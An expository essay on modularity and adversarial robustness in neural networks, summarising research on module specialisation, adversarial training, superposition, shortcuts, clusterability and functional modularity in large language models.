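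### Why modules fail to specialise

One explanation is the way these systems combine their modules. The output is the sum of the modules' outputs, each multiplied by that module's share. The gradient each module receives is multiplied by the same share, so a module with a share of 0.9 receives a gradient 18 times as large as one with a share of 0.05. A module that falls behind early may therefore learn too slowly to catch up. Since one flexible module can learn several rules, the loss may still fall while other modules remain unused.

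Modules can also learn from information that belongs to another part of the task. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues studied this in linear networks in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024). One of their tasks has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. The network receives each object's three features, coded as 1 or −1, and a separate input that identifies the object. Some outputs depend on a single feature, such as colour, while others are unique to one object.

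A network can learn the colour output by using the colour input or by memorising the right answer for each object. Any mixture of the two can fit all eight examples perfectly. Suppose a linear network has no hidden layer and its weights start at zero. All eight examples change the weight from the colour input, but only one changes each weight from an object input. The colour weight therefore grows eight times as fast and ends up supplying 8/9 of the answer, while memorisation supplies the rest.

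Jarvis and colleagues proved that, in their family of tasks, undivided networks always mix these sources, even with a hidden layer. Giving the colour output its own module doesn't prevent this if that module still receives the object inputs. Only completely separating both the inputs and the outputs does. By this standard, even a network that takes 8/9 of its answer from colour counts as mixing the sources.

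The separation matters when data are scarce. Memorising all eight objects requires all eight examples, but a module that receives only the three features can learn their effects from three random examples 57% of the time, and from four 91% of the time.

The researchers then trained convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits. Each network had to identify the separate digits and assign the whole number one of 1,000 labels. In an undivided network, the training error on the separate digits could not fall fully until the error on the whole number was low. A network with separate layers for the two kinds of label avoided this problem, and its digit labels were the only ones that generalised well. It did not need the complete separation that the linear theory requires, since both sets of layers received the whole image.

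### New combinations of familiar parts

Separating the inputs does not guarantee that a network will handle new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a given position, with the horizontal and vertical coordinates entering through separate neurons. In one version, they left spots in a central square out of the training images, although every horizontal and vertical coordinate in that square appeared in other images.

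When the researchers requested a spot inside the square, the networks drew several spots, superimposing remembered images that shared one coordinate with the requested spot. Measurements showed that later layers had mixed the coordinates again. The networks handled new combinations much better when changes to the architecture, with added regularisation, made them turn each coordinate into an image-sized pattern before combining the two. Specially chosen training data had a similar effect. It therefore matters how far the separation continues through the network and whether the final combination suits the task.

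More varied data can also help networks without built-in modules. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that standard networks handle new combinations better when they train on a wider variety of combinations, and that adding more images alone is not enough. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites earlier findings that many common architectural constraints are insufficient, and that networks with separate representations can still fail by memorising examples or using shortcuts.

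Modular solutions also remain hard to find. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent misses clean solutions made of reusable parts even when the task allows them. The paper finds such solutions by removing connections, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

### Selection by the loss or by engineers

Better extrapolation cannot lead training to select for modularity within a single run, because the loss includes no examples from the region where modular networks have that advantage. Resistance to noise can do so only if the noise is present during training. Lower training loss could also do so, most plausibly when a task has many separate parts and more examples than the network can memorise. Large language models may meet these conditions. EMO, for example, was trained on about 70 tokens per parameter.

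Gradient descent can miss a modular solution with lower loss if it has no downhill route to it. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, learned modules specialised more than modules with randomly assigned shares, but much less than matched modules. This is consistent with training selecting for specialisation to some extent but stopping well short of the best solution.

Engineers compare complete networks, so they can select for any of the three benefits. In the experiments in *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), a few recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, learned to combine familiar operations. Success depended on minor random factors, such as the order of the tasks, and not on the starting weights. The paper therefore proposed making selection part of training by combining gradient descent with an evolutionary method that favours these rare networks.

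Selection by engineers doesn't always favour modules. On Boopathy and colleagues' original sine-wave task, an engineer choosing between ordinary training runs would have kept the non-modular network, because it needed less data. The modular design became the better choice only after the researchers found a way to give its modules suitable starting weights.

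## Training for robustness, and robustness that comes without it

Engineers can train for robustness directly by including disturbed inputs in the training loss, which is the standard way to get adversarial robustness. This greatly raises accuracy on altered images, but it has serious drawbacks, and accuracy remains well below that on unaltered images. Networks trained without disturbed inputs are usually easy to fool with adversarial ones, although they often cope fairly well with ordinary changes in the data.

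### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights w that minimise the average loss L(w; x, y) over inputs x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over w the average of [ max L(w; x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

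Here δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually contains every change that alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount, ε. Minimising this quantity is called adversarial training.

In each training step, the algorithm first attacks the images with several gradient steps, pulling back any pixel that exceeds the limit. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using the altered images instead of the originals.

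The search for the worst change cannot try every possible change, so it might miss the most harmful ones. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended at many different altered images, but their losses were all about the same. Other gradient searches are therefore unlikely to do much better, although isolated worse points could exist. When ε was large, networks trained with a search of only one large step learned to resist that step but had no robustness against a longer search.

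For a linear classifier, N(x) = w · x, the worst change moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers yN(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 loses 10ε, while one with a single weight of 1 loses only ε. A penalty on the sum of squared weights would be the same for both, but adversarial training favours the second if the two fit the unaltered data equally well.

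### Results on CIFAR-10

In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network labelled 95.2% of new, unaltered images correctly. An adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of them correctly, and its accuracy fell to 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. Robustness was easier to achieve on the handwritten digits of MNIST. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single-step attack, while an adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

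Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although networks of the same size could learn to classify unaltered images. A robust classifier's boundary has to avoid a whole region around each example, so it may need a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the examples.

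By 2024, the best accuracy under attacks of this size was 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to 74%, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary networks are close to 100% on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million images from image generators, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Each training step also took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because it included a ten-step search for altered images.

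To estimate what more computation would achieve, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss with

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term remains however large they become, although better artificial images reduce it. From this fit, the researchers predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting near that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used.

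People also seem to reach only about 90% on attacked images. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about a tenth of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels. An attacked picture of a horse, for instance, might look like something else, but the benchmark still counts only "horse" as correct. The network is therefore about 16 percentage points below human performance, though it is 26 points below a perfect score. A 16-point gap is still large for tiny pictures in ten classes. Extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude is also risky, and a better training method could change the curve.

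### Other kinds of perturbation

Adversarial training selects for resistance to the changes in S. Resistance to anything else would have to come as a byproduct.

Mądry and colleagues tested this by limiting the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. Their MNIST network, trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, seemed to keep good accuracy against changes of length 4.5. The training had covered some longer changes than that, since changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4. But an attacker limited to length 4.5 can also turn 20 pixels from black to white, which the training never included.

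The test relied on gradients, which can miss a weakness. Schott and colleagues reported in 2018 that the same MNIST network was in fact highly susceptible to length-limited changes. Its resistance did not carry over even between two simple ways of measuring the size of a change. Its accuracy also dropped sharply against per-pixel changes, the kind it was trained on, once they rose a little above 0.3.

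### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation, based on the data, of why ordinary training leaves networks fragile. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If each input has a label y of 1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful when that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input.

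Suppose that one input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 10,000 inputs are mostly noise, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker can change every input by 0.06.

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
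| The strong input | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| The average of the weak inputs | 0.95 | −0.95 |

A classifier that minimises the ordinary loss relies almost entirely on the weak inputs, and the attacker can reverse nearly all its answers. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The example also shows how adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered data, as it did on CIFAR-10, because a robust classifier has to ignore the real information in the weak inputs.

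To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a random new label, then altered its pixels slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a network from scratch on these images, and it achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, even though its training set looked completely mislabelled to a person.

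The visible shapes in the training set had almost no relation to the labels, so the new network must have learned from the small alterations. Since it recognised real cats, the alterations must have contained patterns that real photographs of cats also contain. In another version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that learned the visible shapes from that set would call real dogs cats, so any success on ordinary photographs must come from the fragile patterns.

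Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile features from the training data. For each photograph, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the photograph. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks in the loss, were accurate and fairly robust. Images built in the same way from an ordinary network's representations gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore produce a more robust network if the data contain few useful fragile features. The robustness still depended on adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network had determined which features the new images kept.

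On this account, training selects for any feature that lowers the loss, and networks become fragile because some of those features are fragile. The account doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues mention work by Nakkiran, who constructed altered images that fool a network but can't be used to train a new network to classify ordinary photographs.

### Features that share neurons

Another explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so some of the features' directions must overlap. When the network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once, because a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small unwanted responses. But an attacker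 can slightly activate many overlapping features so that the interference adds up.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let each feature have a direction vᵢ of length 1, and suppose that the directions are spread evenly, so that no part of the space is more crowded than another. Leaving out the ReLU, the response for feature i is the sum of xⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the features j. An input change of length r can raise this response by at most r times

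√(Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²) = √(M/d)

With 20 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is 1, and the attacker can't do better than changing the feature itself. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced small networks of this kind, which compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. In its experiments, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but the paper leaves open how much of the fragility of real networks this explains.

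*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) made the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained networks with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons and varied how often each feature was active. Rarer features led to more superposition and usually to greater vulnerability, though vulnerability dipped when features settled into pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and it halved average interference in the networks they compared most closely. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

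Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which each input counts as evidence for one class and the right label is the class with the most evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the right label after every attack and exclude changes that really did alter the class. When a network had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes, the attacks found by a gradient search closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When it had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes made the networks less robust.

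The same study offers a reason why an attack made for one network often fools another. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when the data tied the classes together in a fixed order, which led all the networks to nearly the same arrangement.

### Interference in real classifiers

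The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because nobody knows the full list of features. Stevinson and colleagues used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as features and narrowed the last layer of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They measured how an attack on one class affected the scores for unrelated classes and compared this with the effects predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions.

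Ordinary classifiers rarely have such a narrow layer, but they may use only part of a wide one. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the weight decay in a network with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Engineers who add weight decay to improve generalisation could therefore increase interference without intending to.

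But these correlations describe the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), notes that the transformers' adversarial robustness was low and nearly constant across all widths of the last layer. Networks with ten dimensions for ten classes were still fragile, so overlap between the classes can't be the only cause. Overlap between features in earlier layers might contribute, but this experiment did not measure it.

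Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to hidden layers in versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, adversarially trained at different strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that reconstructs a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder could reconstruct its activity with a given number of directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training might also simplify a layer's activity in some other way, and they had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and test whether that affected robustness.

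A different measure gave a different result. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly they share the layer's activity. If pᵢ is the share of feature i, the effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should lower this number. Adversarial training lowered it in narrow networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but raised it in wide networks and on easy tasks, sometimes doubling it with two classes. In ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones.

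Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those without it do so by dropping some. Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the real features, so neither is conclusive. The survey concludes that shared directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but nobody has established how common this is in deep networks.

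### Whether the two explanations compete

Good accuracy after training on relabelled images fits both explanations. Gorton and Lewis argue that an attack activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with its target, so a new network could learn something useful from the mixture.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to explain the link using a small network trained to reconstruct 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represent fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none of them at the two highest levels. On this view, superposition falls because adversarial training removes fragile features, leaving fewer features to store.

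The design made this outcome likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacker could change the input by a total length of about 1 or more, enough to overwhelm any of them. Dropping a weak feature also raised the loss very little, because the loss was the squared error. In a real classifier, however, a fragile feature may matter a lot for accuracy, as the average of the weak inputs does in the example above.

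In both explanations fragility is a byproduct of training, but they differ about what training selects for. If the cause is fragile features, training selects for using every predictive pattern, and a wider network would remain fragile as long as the fragile patterns are in the data. If the cause is interference, training selects for representing many features in a limited space, and a wider network should be less fragile. The theorems on margin maximisation point to a third cause, because the networks they describe are fragile even though they have more neurons than a robust solution needs and a robust classifier could label the data equally well.

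### Accuracy on shifted data

Most changes in the data are not attacks. For example, a classifier may be given photographs from a different camera, hospital or country, and its training loss usually includes no such photographs.

Even so, accuracy on familiar data is a good guide to accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared many models on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from different hospitals.

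Miller and colleagues propose an explanation based on data with Gaussian noise. In a simple version, a linear classifier is right whenever its signal exceeds the noise, so its accuracy depends on the ratio of the two. If a shift reduces this ratio by 30% for every classifier, one with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 80% falls to about 72%, so the better one stays ahead. If the shift instead adds noise in some directions only, the classifiers that rely most on those directions are hurt most, and their ranking can change.

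Training that selects for accuracy on familiar data also tends to improve accuracy on shifted data, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap between the two. A network is robust in a stronger sense if it does better on shifted data than other networks with the same accuracy on familiar data.

CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, is strikingly robust without having been trained for robustness. Possible reasons included its captions, its training method and the size of its dataset. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these one by one and ruled them out as the main cause. Changing the source of the training images from ImageNet to a broader collection called YFCC substantially changed the models' robustness. The paper concludes that the training data accounts for most of CLIP's robustness, and that captions helped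 mainly by making such data easier to assemble.

Training on sketches, odd angles and poor lighting selects for handling them, just as training on blurred images selects for tolerating blur. An image unlike those an ImageNet network was trained on may be fairly familiar to CLIP. In that case, some of CLIP's apparent robustness to distribution shift is ordinary generalisation from broader training data.

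### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and the background (grass or sand) matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures. Suppose also that the network can judge the animal's shape correctly only 90% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. When shape and background disagree, the background is more likely to be right, so following it gives the lowest loss. If the animals later appear on either background equally often, a network that follows the background is right half the time, while one that follows the shape is still right 90% of the time.

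Here training selects for reliance on the background, and failure on the new pictures is a byproduct. The loss would favour neither cue if the two always agreed, as colour and shape did in the green triangles example. When the loss favours the background, the remedy is to change the data. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify images by texture. They usually classified a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Repainting the training images in random artistic styles made texture an unreliable cue, and networks trained on the repainted images relied more on shape and were more robust to many distortions.

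Shortcuts resemble the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, but the two fail under different conditions. A photograph's background is hard to change by altering each pixel slightly, so it can be a robust feature in the adversarial sense and still mislead a network on shifted data.

### Language models

Someone attacking a language model may seek a harmful answer instead of a wrong label, and there is no simple limit on how much they may change the text. In 2025, Howe and colleagues reported that larger language models were not consistently more robust on several classification tasks unless their training included attacks. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but more computation, because each example takes more computation to process. Attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computation. They gained more from the extra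 computation than defenders did in these tests, although the trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with much larger models.

Longer reasoning can also make a model more robust. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, resisted many kinds of attack better when they reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models against those attacks, so the improvement was a byproduct of reasoning ability or of other training. In some cases, longer reasoning did not help. Later that year, Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit in smaller open models when the reasoning was hidden from attackers. When attackers had access to the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust.

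## Modules measured in trained networks

Researchers have also looked for modules in networks that nobody designed to be modular. Some divide a network by its wiring, and others by what its neurons or weights do. These measurements describe networks after training, so explaining any modules requires comparing these networks with untrained ones or ones trained on something else.

### Clusters in small image classifiers

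In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, researchers trained small fully connected classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10. They then pruned each network as training continued, deleting the weights closest to zero in stages until 10% were left. Finally, they used a clustering algorithm to divide each pruned network's neurons into four groups.

Dividing the normalised cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads out of the group. In untrained, unpruned networks, this share was about 57% to 61%. Each row of the table gives averages for ten pruned networks. The researchers compared each network with 320 shuffled copies.

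| Dataset | Dropout | Share leaving the group, trained | Share leaving the group, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 50.0% | 51.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 46.0% | 51.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 47.0% | 49.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 43.2% | 50.3% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 51.5% | 50.0% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 46.0% | 49.9% | 9 of 10 |

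Dropout made the clusters clearer on all three datasets, which is consistent with the later experiments with noise. Without dropout, the trained networks differed from their shuffled copies by only a few points, and five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all of their copies. Even in the most modular group, links between clusters accounted for over 40% of the link strength. The researchers called the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

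### Whether training selects for the clusters

They nevertheless concluded that gradient descent with pruning "selects for modularity". Their main evidence came from images made of random pixels with random labels. Networks given 60,000 of these images learned nothing. They were no more clustered than untrained networks before pruning, and no more clustered than their shuffled copies after it. Ten networks given only 3,000 images, without dropout, memorised all the labels. After pruning, each was more clustered than all of its shuffled copies. Gradient steps therefore don't produce the clusters unless the network learns something.

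This shows selection of modularity, in Sober's sense, but the experiments didn't test whether clustering itself lowers the loss. Shuffling a network makes it less clustered and would also make its loss much higher, but it destroys everything the network has learned, so the higher loss can't be attributed to the missing clusters. Among networks trained in the same way on the same data, accuracy was roughly unrelated to clustering.

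The memorisation result also makes it doubtful that the clusters reflect a division of labour. Random labels have no subtasks, yet the networks that memorised them were as clustered as those trained on Fashion-MNIST without dropout. In both cases, 47.0% of the link strength left the groups. Before pruning, the memorising networks were no more clustered than untrained ones. The most likely explanation is therefore that clustering is a by-product of fitting data with few connections, much as it was in the evolutionary experiments with a connection cost. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe modularity as a by-product of learning or memorisation, which fits their results better than "selects for".

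Their 2021 follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, concludes more cautiously that clusterability is common and gives hope that networks are "in some sense modular". It also comes closer to testing selection for modularity, by comparing ten small MNIST networks trained with a penalty that rewards clustering to ten trained without it. Before pruning, the penalty reduced the share of link strength leaving the groups from about 84% to 74%, with twelve groups, and training accuracy barely changed (95.5% without the penalty and 96.1% with it). After pruning, the share fell from 59% to 46%, but training accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.8%. If clustering lowered the loss by itself, more clustering should have helped. The penalty may have hindered training in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against selection for clustering.

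The researchers also clustered the starting weights by strengthening the links within randomly chosen groups and weakening those between them. Fully connected networks kept some of this structure through training and reached the same test accuracy as usual. Some of a trained network's clusters can therefore be left over from its starting weights.

### Larger networks and damage to clusters

The 2021 results for other architectures were mixed. In small convolutional networks, pruning didn't make the wiring more clustered than in shuffled copies. VGG networks, a larger convolutional design, were no more clustered after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 than before it. But six networks that other groups trained on ImageNet were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. One of them, Inception-V3, was also very clustered in absolute terms, probably because its designers built it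 from parallel branches.

To test whether the task affects clustering, the researchers placed two images side by side. In one version, both images showed the same digit and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately. Networks trained on the second version were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies than networks trained on the first, but not in absolute terms. The separable task therefore affected how the weights were arranged, although the effect was small.

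The measure can also mislead. Some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights appeared almost perfectly divided because a few neurons had become nearly disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks until the problem went away.

Wiring alone doesn't reveal what a cluster of neurons does, so in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) disabled each cluster's neurons one layer at a time. They compared the damage with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They formed the clusters from either the weights or correlations between the neurons' activities. The clusters were more likely than random groups to be unusually important, but they weren't always more important on average.

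A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose disabling a random group typically lowers accuracy by 2 points. If accuracy falls by 4 points for each of three of the ten clusters and by 1 point for each of the other seven, the average drop is only 1.9 points. Yet disabling each of those three clusters may do more damage than disabling any of the 19 random groups it is compared with, a result expected by chance for one cluster in twenty.

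Hod and colleagues also found that neurons in the same cluster tended to respond to the same features of the input, but not to the same class labels. The wiring of these networks therefore gives some information about what their neurons do.

### Separate weights for the same operation

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules by function rather than by wiring. They froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that kept each weight or set it to zero. They trained the mask to perform well on one chosen function, with a penalty for every weight kept, so the remaining weights formed a small subnetwork for that function.

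In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which to perform. The subnetworks for the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the hidden layers, so the networks had partly specialised. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

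In another experiment, the networks had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. The trained networks used largely different weights for each sum instead of reusing one addition routine. In an ordinary feedforward network, the subnetwork for the first sum was 100% accurate on that sum but only 1% accurate on the second, which is chance level. Removing that subnetwork left accuracy at 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that could have computed the sums one after the other, removing the first sum's subnetwork left accuracy at 2% on the first sum and did not affect the second.

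Sharing therefore depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both carry signals to the right place and transform them. The loss also doesn't directly reward reuse, because it measures errors, and a network that learns addition twice can make as few errors as one that learns it once. With enough training data for both sums, the only benefit of reuse would be using fewer weights, which ordinary training doesn't reward.

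Masks are limited as evidence of modules because training one may assemble a subnetwork that the original network never used as a unit. Ramanujan and colleagues have shown that even networks with random weights contain subnetworks that classify images well. Removing the subnetwork and testing what is left, as in the experiment with two sums, therefore gives stronger evidence than measuring the subnetwork's own accuracy.

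### Four kinds of task in large language models

Han and colleagues ran the largest recent study of functional modularity, testing six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. In a physical reasoning task, a model might have to judge whether an object floats, and in a social one, how somebody feels after losing a competition.

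To estimate each neuron's importance from the paired prompts described earlier, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which gives the neuron the score

(activity on the original prompt − activity on the altered prompt) × slope

The slope measures how much the model's preference for the original answer rises when the neuron's activity rises slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2 after "the keys" and 0.5 after "the key", and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron that detects plurals but doesn't affect the verb has a score of zero. Because the slope is measured at a single point, the score only approximates the effect of changing the neuron.

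The top 0.1% of neurons for each task numbered between 1,311 and 2,523, depending on the model. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, this corresponds to about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

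The researchers then tested the selected neurons by running the model on one task while giving the top neurons for another task the activities they would have had on the altered prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The model was scored as correct on a pair of prompts only if it preferred the right answer on both, so guessing would score 25%.

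| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disabling a domain's neurons lowered performance more on that domain's tasks than on other tasks, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for social reasoning. The pattern held in all six models. However, the overall average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations of tasks. Many of its tasks are also very similar, such as the same sum written in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points within domains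 and 2.4 points across them, which is still a large difference.

### How much depends on the method

The separation is strongest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.4. Larger sets overlap more for purely mathematical reasons, but the researchers also think the additional neurons are less specialised. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, changing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within domains and about 17 across them.

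The size of the drop also depends on how the neurons are damaged. The original method replaced their activities with ones from an altered prompt, which push the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers used averages or zeros instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the drops within domains were only about 2 to 9 points, compared with 6 to 33 under the original method, though they were still larger than the drops across domains. The 25.9-point figure therefore measures how well misleading signals in these neurons can change an answer, not the much smaller effect of losing the neurons.

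Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but scored far below chance on the others, usually because it chose the same answer for both prompts. Overlap within its domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance. The researchers conclude that the separation depends on being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size, data and later training, so ability is only one possible reason for its lower ratio.

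Prompts for tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers grouped the tasks by prompt similarity instead of by their neurons. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Grouping by neurons scored 0.78. Grouping by the meaning of whole sentences scored 0.39, by average word meaning 0.36, by word counts 0.12 and by the model's input codes for words 0.04.

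Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after the researchers controlled for each kind of similarity. But the estimated effect was 0.14 with the control for sentence meaning and 0.38 to 0.47 with the others, so similar meaning may account for a substantial part of the overlap. Tasks in a domain can also have similar formats and answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples, and the arithmetic tasks all called for numbers.

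### The comparison with the brain

Han and colleagues argue that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems because it arose separately in brains and language models, as echolocation did in bats and whales. Brains might be modular because keeping most neurons quiet saves energy. A language model's loss includes no energy penalty, so Han and colleagues are right that specialised neurons can develop without an energy limit.

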